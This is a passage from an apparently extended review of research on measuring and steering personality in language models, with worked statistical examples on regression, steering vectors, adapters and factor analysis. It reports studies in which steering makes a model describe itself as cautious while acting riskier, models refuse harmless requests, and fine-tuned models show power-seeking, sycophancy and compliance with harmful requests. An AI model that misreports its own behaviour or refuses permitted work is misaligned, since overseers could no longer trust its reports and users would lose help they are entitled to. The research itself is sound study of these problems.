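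Step 3 is needed because an activation contains far more numbers than a study has personas. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers per activation, so a regression on all of those numbers could exactly reproduce any set of scores for 275 personas, even random ones. With ten coordinates, random scores would give an R² of about 10/274, or 0.04. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, can use all the numbers instead, but the researcher must then choose the penalty without looking at the held-out personas.

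The figure to report is R² on the held-out personas, which is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared deviations from the mean score. It is zero if the predictions are no better than guessing the mean, and negative if they are worse. Similar personas, such as the wraith and the ghost, should stay on the same side of the split, since a regression fitted to one will easily predict the other's score.

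No published study appears to have linked questionnaire scores to the components of Lu and colleagues' 275 roles, so it is unknown whether, for example, the Qwen component that runs from caregivers to hackers predicts agreeableness scores.

### 406 fictional characters

In the closest study, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025), Llama 3.3 70B answered a 50-item Big Five inventory as each of 406 fictional characters, from series such as *The Sopranos* and *Succession*. For every item, the model chose a level of agreement and explained the choice in character. The ratings gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations served as a description of the character.

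The researchers then put each description in the system prompt and asked the model ten general questions, such as what the primary colours are or when it had made a difficult decision. At every layer, they recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, the average over the prompt and the average over the reply. For each trait, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score s and fitted

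s = w·a + b + error

where a is the average activation and the list of weights w is the trait's direction.

Averaging made the directions more stable but left each regression with at most 41 rows, because ten items scored from 1 to 5 allow only 41 different totals. With 8,192 unknown weights, each regression could have fitted the scores perfectly whatever the activations contained, so evidence for the directions has to come from tests on new material.

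Frising and Balcells prompted the model with adjectives known to load positively or negatively on each trait, then projected its activations onto the trait directions. The projections cleanly separated the positive adjectives from the negative ones, especially in the middle to late layers, so the directions capture something about the traits beyond the wording of the 50 items. This doesn't show that the directions would predict the scores of new characters. Testing that would require leaving some characters out of the regression.

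It would be best to leave out whole series, because characters from the same series share a setting and a way of speaking. The descriptions also contain many clues to who the character is. ChatGPT-5 named Tony Soprano as the most likely match for his description, with 95 per cent confidence.

The scores and the activations also came from the same model, so the directions link Llama's answers about a character to its activations while playing that character. The characters came from an online quiz that has volunteers' ratings, like those Geng and colleagues used. A regression could use these ratings in place of the model's own answers.

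Frising and Balcells also steered the model by adding a trait direction at the last token of the prompt. In a forced-choice test, the model picked the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, five typical of extraverts and five typical of introverts. With the direction learned from prompt averages, its choices moved in steps from one extreme to the other as the steering grew stronger. The direction learned from the last token shifted the choices only to a split of about 60 to 40. When the prompt also contained a character description, steering had no effect, and the model's choices followed the description.

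Frising and Balcells saw little effect of steering on open-ended replies, which they judged by reading them, without a scoring method. They suggest that the context of a request, such as customer support, may override the steering.

### Why nearly orthogonal directions can still be related

Frising and Balcells compared their regression directions with the directions of highest variance, which they found by singular value decomposition. At the last token, the two kinds of direction were almost orthogonal. The highest-variance directions were similar across traits, which Frising and Balcells took as a sign that these directions contain no information about the traits. Steering along them had no systematic effect on the forced choices, which is some further evidence for this view. The orthogonality is not evidence for it, as a small example shows.

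Suppose an activation has only two numbers:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Here s is the trait score and n is something unrelated, such as the formality of the text. They are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The exact predictor of s is x₁ − x₂, so a regression gives the weights (1, −1). The variances of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 1 and their covariance is 1, which makes the first principal component (0.85, 0.53). Its cosine with the weights is

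(0.85 − 0.53)/√2 = 0.23

or an angle of 77 degrees. Yet a persona's score on this component is 0.85s + 1.38n, which has a correlation of 0.53 with the trait. If n had a variance of 4, the cosine would be only 0.06, but the correlation would still be 0.26.

The weights and the component point in such different directions because the regression uses x₂ to cancel the n in x₁. On its own, x₂ is unrelated to the trait, but it gets as large a weight as x₁. When the trait rises by 1, x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ stays the same, so the trait varies along the axis (1, 0).

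Stefan Haufe and colleagues explained this difference between weights and axes in 2014, in work on brain imaging. They correct for it by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. In the example, this gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.85 with the first component.

The dot product of the regression weights with a component equals the covariance between the component's scores and the trait, divided by the component's variance. Dividing by the variance shrinks the dot product most for the components with the most variance. A small cosine between the weights and the leading component is therefore unsurprising, even if that component is related to the trait.

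A direct test would correlate the characters' scores on each component with their trait scores, and Frising and Balcells have published the data. Another useful check is whether the decomposition subtracted the mean activation first. If it did not, the leading direction would mostly reflect what all the activations have in common, which would explain why it was similar for different traits.

The distinction between weights and axes also matters for steering. Adding (1, −1) to an activation raises x₁ and lowers x₂, but a real change in the trait would leave x₂ unchanged. The difference between the average activations of high and low scorers lies along (1, 0), because n averages out.

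*The Steerable Self* found that adding a mean-difference vector gave the most consistent control over Big Five traits in small Llama models, raising judged scores by about 25 per cent at the best layer. Steering with a probe, a direction trained to predict the trait, was unreliable even though both methods peaked at the same layers. Sheta's *Not Neurotic Enough!* seems to describe the same experiments and reports that activation addition was the only method that reliably raised and lowered all five traits.

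Regression directions can still work, as the forced-choice test showed. Averaging the characters with equal scores before the regression may have helped by removing much of the unrelated variation.

### Do the Big Five have separate directions?

Frising and Balcells's directions for the five traits were close to orthogonal. Regression weights can be orthogonal even when the traits are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the scores on two traits that correlate at 0.5. The regression weights for predicting the scores from x₁ and x₂ are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. The mean-difference vectors lie along (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which have a cosine of 0.8.

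Studies that use mean differences find overlap between trait vectors. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, built a vector for each Big Five trait from 5,000 texts high in the trait and 5,000 low in it. When they applied principal component analysis to the five vectors, the first three components explained 93 to 96 per cent of the variance in four models. However, three components would explain 75 per cent even if the vectors were orthogonal and equally long, because subtracting the mean from five vectors leaves only four components.

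In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a separate vector for each pole of each trait and described the vectors as approximately orthogonal. But the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" overlapped, perhaps because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive. Adding both the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors raised scores for extraversion and agreeableness on an inventory the researchers had rewritten as scenarios.

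Some vectors had much stronger effects than others. At the highest strength tested, the "careless" vector raised the judged score for carelessness from 3 to 96 out of 100, while the "self-interested" vector raised the score for self-interest only from 8 to 21. Feng and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to safety training.

If trait vectors overlap, a researcher can make them orthogonal before steering. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) compared unconstrained, partly orthogonal and fully orthogonal vectors in two 8-billion-parameter models. The unconstrained vectors overlapped substantially. Making them orthogonal did not make their effects on behaviour independent, and it could weaken the steering.

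The two-trait example shows how both problems can arise. Removing the first vector's direction, (1, 0.5), from the second vector, (0.5, 1), leaves (−0.3, 0.6). This new vector is orthogonal to the first but only 60 per cent as long as the original second vector. Because x₁ is the score on the first trait, adding the new vector also lowers that score by 0.3.

The angle between two steering vectors is a poor guide to side effects, meaning how much steering towards one behaviour changes another. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered Gemma and Qwen models along directions for various behaviours and measured the changes in the others. On held-out data, the cosines between vectors explained almost none of the differences in side effects, with R² between −0.08 and 0.09. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had the same variance raised R² to between 0.16 and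 0.23. Even vectors with little overlap sometimes had significant side effects.

Other groups have had more success with orthogonal vectors. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trained the five trait vectors in sequence, accounting for how the earlier ones had already shifted the activations. The resulting vectors were nearly orthogonal and allowed control over several traits at once.

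*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) also reports a benefit, but some interference remained. The researchers partly attribute this to their training examples, which included hardly any replies that were warm without being sycophantic. Adjusting the vectors afterwards can do little to separate two traits that always occur together in the examples.

Two traits combined may also involve something that neither has alone. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to score more than 2,100 fictional characters on eight tendencies from Carl Jung's theory of personality types. For each tendency, they computed a vector by taking the difference in activations between the ten highest and ten lowest scorers. For pairs of tendencies, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and computed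 a new vector in the same way.

A weighted sum of the two single vectors came closer to the joint vector than sums of unrelated vectors did, but it left a substantial part of the joint vector unexplained. Some of that part may be noise, since each vector depends on just 20 characters and the joint vector usually depends on a different 20.

### Directions that change answers but not actions

A direction learned from questionnaire scores may control only how a model fills in questionnaires. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by steering four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They applied each vector at the same strength while the model answered two questionnaires and, separately, while it played two games. One was the card game from Han and colleagues' study. In the other, the model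 decides how far to inflate a balloon that may burst.

Some vectors came from descriptions of risk-takers or from Big Five profiles typical of them, some from the model's own choices in a game, and some from instructions to take or avoid risks in a game. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test had a clear effect, defined as more than 3.5 standard deviations beyond the average effect of random directions.

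| Source of the vectors | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions for the game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Steering vectors derived from personality descriptions changed the models' self-descriptions but not their play in the games, even with stronger steering. Vectors derived from a model's choices in one game strongly affected its play in that game but had only 7 per cent of that effect in the other, so they did not capture a general tendency to take risks.

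Instructions seemed to influence both self-report and behaviour. But an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible also contains a surface cue, the reference to large quantities. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the part of the vectors that reflected such cues, only 32 per cent of the effect on behaviour remained.

The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly orthogonal to those that changed self-reports, and each kind kept 92 to 102 per cent of its effect after the researchers removed the other from it. When they combined one of each with opposite signs, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

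This result covers one trait in four small models, but it raises a serious concern that any regression on questionnaire scores may find a direction for self-description and miss the one for behaviour. A careful study would therefore run a second regression on the same personas and activations, using task scores instead of questionnaire scores.

### Scoring a model from its activations

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, replaced the model's questionnaire answers with a measurement of its activations. Their method is called Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation, or PVNI. For each Big Five trait, the model answers questions under three prompts: one that promotes the trait, one that suppresses it, and a neutral one. A judge model scores the first two sets of answers from 0 to 100. With h₊, h₋ and h₀ as the average activations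 under the three prompts, and J₊ and J₋ as the judge's average scores, the method calculates

c = (h₀ − h₋)·(h₊ − h₋) / |h₊ − h₋|²

score = J₋ + c(J₊ − J₋)

The number c measures how far the neutral activation lies along the line from low to high. If the judge's scores are 10 and 90 and c is 0.4, the model's score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

Ma and colleagues compared PVNI with two inventories and with direct judging of open-ended answers, using ten versions of the prompts for each. PVNI's scores varied least between versions for every trait and model. The table gives two examples, with the mean and standard deviation of the scores when the questions changed.

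| Method | Extraversion, Qwen 2.5-7B | Neuroticism, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 50-item inventory | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 42.5 ± 10.4 |
| 120-item inventory | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 30.6 ± 8.9 |
| Judged answers | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 12.1 ± 3.1 |
| PVNI | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

The lower spread is useful, but it doesn't show that the scores are right, since a method that always returned 50 would have no spread. The methods also disagree widely. For Llama's neuroticism, the judge scored open-ended answers at 12, while PVNI gave 32. One possible reason is that PVNI assumes the judged score rises linearly as the activation moves from one pole to the other.

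Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the neutral activation may not lie near this line. Suppose the low pole is at (0, 0), the high pole at (4, 0) and the neutral activation at (2, 5). Then c is 0.5, so the model appears to be halfway between the poles, even though the neutral activation is farther from each pole than the poles are from each other. About 14 per cent (4/29) of the squared distance from the low pole to the neutral activation lies along the line. Reporting this percentage with each score would show readers which scores to distrust.

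The method also limits c to between 0 and 1, so the score would not show it if a default Assistant were more conscientious than the same model prompted to be conscientious.

### One sparse feature for each trait

A trait vector can mix the trait with anything else that differs between the two sets of texts. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for more specific directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks an activation into a sum of fixed directions, called features, only a few of which are active at any time. They used one that other researchers had trained for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model.

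For each Big Five trait, they had a language model write 500 pairs of reactions to the same situations, with one reaction in each pair high in the trait and the other low. They kept features that were active in at least a fifth of either the high or the low reactions, and in at least 80 more reactions from one group than from the other. They then steered the model along each feature at several strengths and checked whether its replies stayed coherent and moved from one pole of the trait to the other. The table shows how often the five selected features were active before and after a rewrite that changed the words and sentence structure.

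| Trait | High / low, original | High / low, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 | 224 / 64 |
| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 | 349 / 20 |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 | 446 / 148 |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 | 252 / 101 |
| Openness | 234 / 102 | 208 / 113 |

The conscientiousness feature was as selective after the rewrite as before, which is good evidence that it responds to meaning. For neuroticism, the difference fell from 274 reactions to 151, so that feature probably depends partly on particular words. The agreeableness feature was inactive in about 60 per cent of the agreeable reactions, so it can't represent the whole trait.

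The steering requirement was also lenient, since a feature could qualify by working on just one of the test questions.

Zhang and colleagues then steered the model along the selected features on the TRAIT scenarios. They had the model write out its reasoning before choosing an option, and counted incoherent replies as invalid. Steering could raise or lower each of the five traits while the replies stayed valid. On a separate test of social abilities, steering improved some results and worsened others, in a pattern the researchers consider consistent with findings about people. This gives the features some support from outside personality tests. But each feature is one selected example, and the study does not establish that any trait has a single feature of its own.

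### Ten adapters for five traits

Researchers can also change a trait by training. *Persona Cartography* trained two adapters for each Big Five trait, one to amplify it and one to suppress it, in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Training began with pairs of replies from a teacher model, as it did for the 134 trait adapters, and continued with text in which the model reflected on itself or talked to itself in character.

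They measured the results with TRAIT's multiple-choice questions and with a judge model that rated free text, after calibrating the judge against a panel validated by people. They ran the full set of tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where all ten adapters changed their trait in both the multiple-choice answers and the text, unlike the risk-taking vectors from personality descriptions. This is less surprising than it would be for a steering vector, because the adapters learned directly from examples of the behaviour and of the self-description.

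Every adapter affected its own trait most but also affected at least one other, even though the character descriptions used in training included an instruction not to vary on the other four traits.

When the researchers combined a suppressor for conscientiousness with an amplifier for extraversion, each trait stayed close to the level its adapter had produced alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. Multiplying an adapter by a larger number generally strengthened its trait, and multiplying by a negative number reversed the effect, but large combined changes damaged the model's general performance.

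The adapters also changed behaviour outside the personality tests. Gemma 3 27B expresses growing frustration when it works on impossible problems, and the neuroticism adapters increased or reduced this frustration as expected. Lowering agreeableness made Llama more likely to comply with harmful requests, which may be because agreeableness includes concern for others as well as compliance.

To separate these effects from those of the training procedure, the researchers trained a control adapter with a description telling the model not to vary on any of the five traits. But the control itself affected Gemma's frustration. When a user wrongly objected to an answer, it also changed how often Llama apologised, by almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did.

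The researchers also looked for a common effect in the weights by applying principal component analysis to the ten adapters and the unmodified Llama model. The last component clearly separated the unmodified model from the adapters. This could be a trace of the shared training, but it would also happen if the adapters had nothing in common. Ten orthogonal changes of equal size all have the same coordinate along their sum, while the unmodified model is at zero. The eleven points vary least in this direction, so it is the last component.

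The other ten adapters should therefore be compared with the control adapter, which better shows what the training does by itself. Suppose a model apologises wrongly in 20 per cent of cases, rising to 45 per cent with the control and 50 per cent with the agreeableness amplifier. The amplifier raises the rate by 30 percentage points, but the control raises it by 25, so amplifying agreeableness adds only five.

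## Building scales from model behaviour instead of human traits

Inventories, trait vectors and adapters for the Big Five all start from words people use to describe each other. Chat models have other habits that their users notice, such as adding disclaimers, ending a reply with an offer of more help, or refusing harmless requests. Researchers can apply the same factor analysis to a list of these habits to see which go together. Han and colleagues found a weak link between models' inventory scores and their actions. One explanation is that human traits are the wrong thing to measure in a model, and analysing these habits also tests that explanation.

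### From 300 items to five factors

Contreras ran this test on 25 models available in early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The questionnaire has 240 statements about twelve habits, roughly half of them worded in reverse, and 60 scenarios in which the model picks one of four responses. The items avoid words such as "always" because they produce uniform answers. Statements about doing something "unnecessarily" also get uniform disagreement, so the items on refusal describe declining requests that others might consider acceptable.

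Each model answered every item 30 times at temperature 1.0, in a new conversation each time. The models also took the 44-item Big Five Inventory, for a total of about 258,000 answers. Contreras used the first 15 runs to look for factors and kept the other 15 to check them.

The factor analysis covered only the 240 statements, because the scenarios have a different answer format. Contreras had planned to use parallel analysis to set the number of factors, but it gave 19, many of them with only a few strong items. Contreras instead compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five, which replicated best and were the easiest to interpret. Contreras kept items that loaded at least 0.40 on one factor and less than 0.30 on all the others, which left 100 items.

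| Factor | Items | How a high scorer describes itself | Alpha | Congruence between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Deference | 26 | Stays within the request and withholds judgement | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Guardedness | 16 | Cautious, declines ambiguous requests | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Boldness | 10 | Original, confident, opinionated | 0.93 | 0.96 |
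| Verbosity | 19 | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The congruences are high, but both halves contain the same 25 models, whose factor scores correlated at 0.965 or more between halves. The congruences therefore show that another 15 runs of these models would give the same factors, but not that another 25 models would. Contreras came closer to testing that by leaving out each of the 17 developers in turn. Most of the factors held up well, but the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models. In a confirmatory analysis of the second half, the comparative fit index was 0.53, or 0.65 when items could load on several factors, both below the planned minimum of 0.90.

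None of the 25 correlations between the five factors and the Big Five was significant after correction for multiple testing. The largest, between boldness and extraversion, was 0.53. With so few models, a correlation had to reach about 0.59 to be significant, so the study could have missed moderate correlations.

### How the scales lost their balance

Contreras wrote about half of the statements in reverse to guard against acquiescence, but after item selection no factor had a mix of regular and reversed items. In the published scoring key, all 55 items for responsiveness and deference are reverse-scored, and none of the 45 items for guardedness, boldness and verbosity are. A model that answered 4 to every item would therefore score 2 on the first two factors and 4 on the other three.

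Twelve items, for example, concern whether the model takes the initiative. The four saying that it does, such as by offering help with a related task, ended up in the verbosity scale, and the eight saying that it does not, such as that it avoids ending on a question, ended up in responsiveness. If models answered by content alone, the two groups should load on the same factor with opposite signs. Some items within a scale also contradict each other. A model scores as more responsive if it denies treating instructions as a starting point, and also if it denies following them exactly.

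The three largest correlations between the models' factor scores have the signs that a general tendency to agree would give them. Responsiveness and deference correlate at 0.43, responsiveness and boldness at −0.63, and deference and guardedness at −0.64. This tendency could not produce five factors by itself, but it could make up part of each. The high alphas are not evidence against this, because Meyer and colleagues found that a tendency to agree raises alpha on unbalanced scales. Contreras acknowledges that it may have inflated the alphas, and reports gaps of at most 0.22 points between forward and reverse-worded items within a factor. But agreeing with either kind of item moves the factor score in the same direction, so a small gap cannot separate the trait from the tendency to agree.

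A further problem with Deference is that it may measure how readily a model accepts a flattering description. Every model scored between 1.01 and 1.98 on the scale, which means they all agreed with nearly all of its 26 statements. Many of these statements describe good conduct, such as acknowledging errors directly or matching the length of an answer to the question.

### Comparing self-reports with behaviour

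To see whether the scales predict anything, Contreras collected 2,500 replies, five from each model to each of 20 prompts. The prompts are casual messages that allow a habit to appear but don't require it. In one, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes, and in another, the user asks when the Roman Empire fell.

A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, giving 906 sets of ratings. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated the full set of 2,500, except that none rated replies by its own developer's models. The people and the judge models used the same five statements, one per factor. One statement was that the reply held back from fully engaging with the request. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

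| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agree fairly well in their ratings, so the models differ in ways that a reader can see. The models' self-descriptions barely reflect these differences. Llama 4 Maverick's self-description scored slightly below average on guardedness, but people rated the model 1.9 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-description scored two standard deviations below average on the same trait, while people rated the model slightly above average.

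Verbosity is the partial exception. Its correlation with human ratings was also positive within 13 of the 20 prompts, with a mean of 0.22. But models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably longer replies (the correlation with word count was 0.12). They tended to offer further help more often (0.35). If the scale measures anything, it seems to be unrequested additions rather than length.

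Contreras concludes that borrowed human vocabulary cannot explain the gap between self-report and behaviour, since these items describe what chat models do. But some of the gap could still come from a mismatch between the scales and the human ratings. People rated each factor with a single statement, and some of the scales cover other things. Only six of the 16 guardedness items come from the set on refusal, and several of the others are about sounding impersonal. A model can raise its deference score by denying that it uses encouraging language, which has little to do with deferring to the user. Most verbosity items describe adding things nobody asked for, which is almost exactly what the raters judged, and this may partly explain why verbosity did better.

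The word counts partly address this objection because they do not depend on anyone's rating. A similar count of refusal phrases was not useful. It correlated −0.42 with human ratings of guardedness, probably because it picked up polite deflections in otherwise helpful replies.

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Low correlations could also come from noisy ratings. Suppose that each observed score is a true value plus random error, and that the errors in two measures are unrelated. Error then adds variance to each measure but no covariance between them, which shrinks the correlation. If reliability is the share of a measure's variance that comes from true values, then

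observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Dividing the observed correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. Charles Spearman published this correction in 1904. The same square root is also the highest correlation one could expect to observe between the two measures.

To estimate the reliability of the human ratings, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into two random halves and correlated the halves across models. Half the ratings are less reliable than the full set, so if the halves correlate at h, the reliability of the full set is 2h/(1 + h). For verbosity, this reliability was 0.31, which implies that the halves correlated at only about 0.18. The self-report score for verbosity had a reliability of 0.994, measured as the correlation between the first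 and last 15 runs. These two reliabilities put a ceiling of √(0.994 × 0.31) = 0.56 on the correlation between self-reports and human ratings. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling gives a corrected correlation of 0.40/0.56 = 0.71.

| Factor | Reliability of human ratings | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
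| Guardedness | 0.62 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The guardedness row is the most informative. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other factor, so noise in the ratings is unlikely to explain its low correlation.

The corrected correlation of 0.71 for verbosity is high but very uncertain. It would be 0.90 if the true reliability of the ratings were 0.20, and 0.57 if the reliability were 0.50. The 95 per cent interval for the observed correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, which includes zero and also values above 1, which are impossible for a correlation.

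The correction also depends on what the researcher counts as error. Contreras used agreement between runs of identical questions, so only the randomness of drawing tokens counts as error. Agreement between question formats would be a much stricter standard. Contreras found that the statements and the scenarios written for the same habits gave unrelated rankings of the models, with a mean correlation of −0.07. It is therefore doubtful that a model has one self-description for a behavioural measure to match, and a model answering a survey may simply be acting as someone who answers surveys.

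### What 25 models can support

With 25 models, the intervals for single factors are roughly ±0.35 to ±0.45. Contreras calculates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40.

The average over the five factors is more precise, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. This interval rules out a moderate average agreement between these self-reports and the human ratings, but the study does not show that verbosity differs from the other factors. The interval for every individual correlation with the human ratings included zero.

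It also cannot show how the results depend on the prompts. For guardedness, the correlation was −0.14 over all 20 prompts but 0.35 over the four designed to elicit it, one of which was to write a thriller scene in which a character gets a fake driving licence. For responsiveness, the correlation was 0.18 over all the prompts but −0.42 over its own four. Both four-prompt correlations rely on only six to nine ratings per model, and neither is significant after correction for multiple tests. The ratings on the responsiveness prompts also had a reliability of about zero. More prompts per habit would be at least as useful as more models.

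Scoring items in the wrong direction can also affect the results of a study this small. An earlier version of Contreras's analysis failed to reverse some items before averaging them. For guardedness, the faulty score correlated −0.42 with the correct one. The earlier version had reported a positive correlation between self-reported guardedness and behaviour, which disappeared after the correction.

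### When the judge is also a model

Self-reports of responsiveness correlated 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who checked the scale only against model judges would have concluded that it worked.

Part of the difference comes from noise, since the judges rated all the replies and people rated only 300. But correcting the human figure for unreliability raises it only to 0.26. Length and formatting don't explain the difference either. When Contreras controlled for word count, amount of formatting and number of exclamation marks, the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to 0.67.

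Model judges and the models' self-reports may share something that human ratings lack. A simpler account is that a single quality lies behind all three measures. If self-reports, people and judges correlate with that quality at a, b and c, then self-reports and people should correlate at ab. The product of the other two correlations is ac × bc = abc², which cannot be larger than ab. The correlation between self-reports and people should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.3, and the observed value was 0.18. The shortfall suggests a second shared influence, but its interval includes zero, so 25 models are too few to reject the simpler account. A direct comparison of 0.53 with 0.18 gave p = 0.04, which would not remain significant after correction for testing five factors.

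Contreras suggests that, if the difference is real, training may have given the judges and the judged models the same idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. Agreement among several judges would not reveal this bias, because they would all share it. Judges can also rely heavily on surface features. Their ratings of verbosity correlated 0.87 with word count, while people's ratings correlated 0.44.

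### Four factors from simulated conversations

Contreras's factors describe differences between models. *Persona Cartography*, which trained the ten Big Five adapters, looked instead for differences between conversations with one model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct held 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each with a simulated user, who was given one of 25 characters and one of 100 scripts. The paper then added each of 72 questions to the end of each conversation and had the model choose between two answers. Forcing a choice avoids acquiescence, but the model may still favour an answer because of its position.

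Principal axis factoring with an oblimin rotation gave four factors, named tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, which is acceptable and more believable than values close to 1. The factors were stable within Llama but replicated only partially in other models and when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the questionnaire.

Many of the 2,500 conversations share a script or a type of user, so they are not independent observations. Some of the variation may also come more from the situation than from the model, since almost any assistant will give a more didactic reply to a user who asks for a lesson. Comparing different models on the same scripts would help separate the two. The answers are also still self-reports, but the model gives them with the whole conversation in its context, so they may be closer to a rating of what it has just done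 than to a general self-description.

The researchers then used the same method as for the Big Five to train two adapters, one to increase initiative, the factor that explained the most variance, and one to reduce it. The first raised the initiative score, while the second had a weaker and less specific effect. Both lowered epistemic caution. The training procedure is a likely cause of that shared drop because the adapters had opposite aims, especially since the researchers' control adapter also had side effects.

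The experiment shows that a factor from such data can serve as a training target, at least in one direction. But the researchers first had to describe the factor in words for a teacher model, so the adapter learned the teacher's idea of initiative. They measured the result by the factor scores. Counting unrequested suggestions in new conversations would be a useful independent check.

### Three factors from altered models

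In their October 2026 study of how trained traits spread to others, Hunter and colleagues used a judge model instead of self-reports. The judge scored each altered model's replies from 0 to 100, on at least 100 test questions per trait. For the factor analysis, they kept 19 of their 24 traits, leaving out those that measure such things as reasoning style, certainty and compliance with harmful requests.

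Each row is a version of a model that the researchers had altered by prompting or training, and each of the three models had between 73 and 89 versions. The researchers subtracted each method's average effect from its rows so that the drift common to all the versions could not form a factor. Parallel analysis supported three factors in two of the models and four in the third, and the researchers kept three in each.

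| Factor | High loadings | Negative loadings |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk affinity 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73 | None of note |
| Second | Agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, caring about animals 0.59 | Punitiveness −0.68, spitefulness −0.44, neuroticism −0.43 |
| Third | Honesty-humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 | Utilitarian ethics −0.29 |

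When the researchers compared each model's factors with the consensus of the other two, the congruence was at least 0.92. With shuffled data, it reached 0.58 only one time in twenty. This is much stronger evidence of replication than Contreras's split halves, because the models differ. But two of the three are versions of the same Qwen model, and all three learned from the same example answers and had the same judge. If the examples of narcissism also contain a lot of risk-taking, for instance, every model that learns from them will show the two together.

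The factor structure partly resembles the human one. Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 predict the side effects of fine-tuning from known correlations between human traits. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the observed effects. The three models' side effects correlated with each other at about 0.69, so the predictions based on human traits captured roughly half of what was predictable.

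Honesty-humility and narcissism belong to separate factors in the models studied, although in people they correlate at about −0.40 and could be expected to form opposite ends of one factor. Training a model to be honest and humble lowered its narcissism by 0.59 on the study's standardised scale, but training it to be narcissistic lowered its honesty-humility by only 0.08. Unexpectedly, fine-tuning on cooperative answers also made models less agreeable, more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

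These factors still depend on the human trait list, which includes agreeableness, neuroticism and narcissism, but the way the traits group together comes from the models. Two traits, self-preservation and utilitarian ethics, fitted none of the factors well.

### Searching for the factors in activations

In an appendix, Hunter and colleagues tested whether behavioural factors also appear inside a model. They used an earlier version of the data, with a different set of 24 traits and six factors instead of three. For each trait, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base and measured how its average activation shifted on 50 neutral prompts, which gave one direction per trait.

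Of the six factors, only empathy reappeared as an axis of the activations more clearly than expected by chance. Traits at opposite ends of a behavioural factor, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, did not move the activations in opposite directions. All 276 cosines between pairs of trait directions were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84.

A shift common to all fine-tuned models, which made up 52 per cent of the size of each direction on average, accounts for much of this but can't fully explain it. If that figure refers to length, two traits whose remaining parts were exactly opposite would have a cosine of 0.52² − 0.85², or about −0.46. If it refers to squared length, their cosine would be 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. Both values are below the lowest observed. When the researchers removed the common shift and repeated the comparison, supposedly opposite traits were no more opposed than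 random pairs (p = 0.68).

In the 134-adapter study, by contrast, all five factors from the adapters reappeared in the activations of the prompted model. Several differences in design could explain this:

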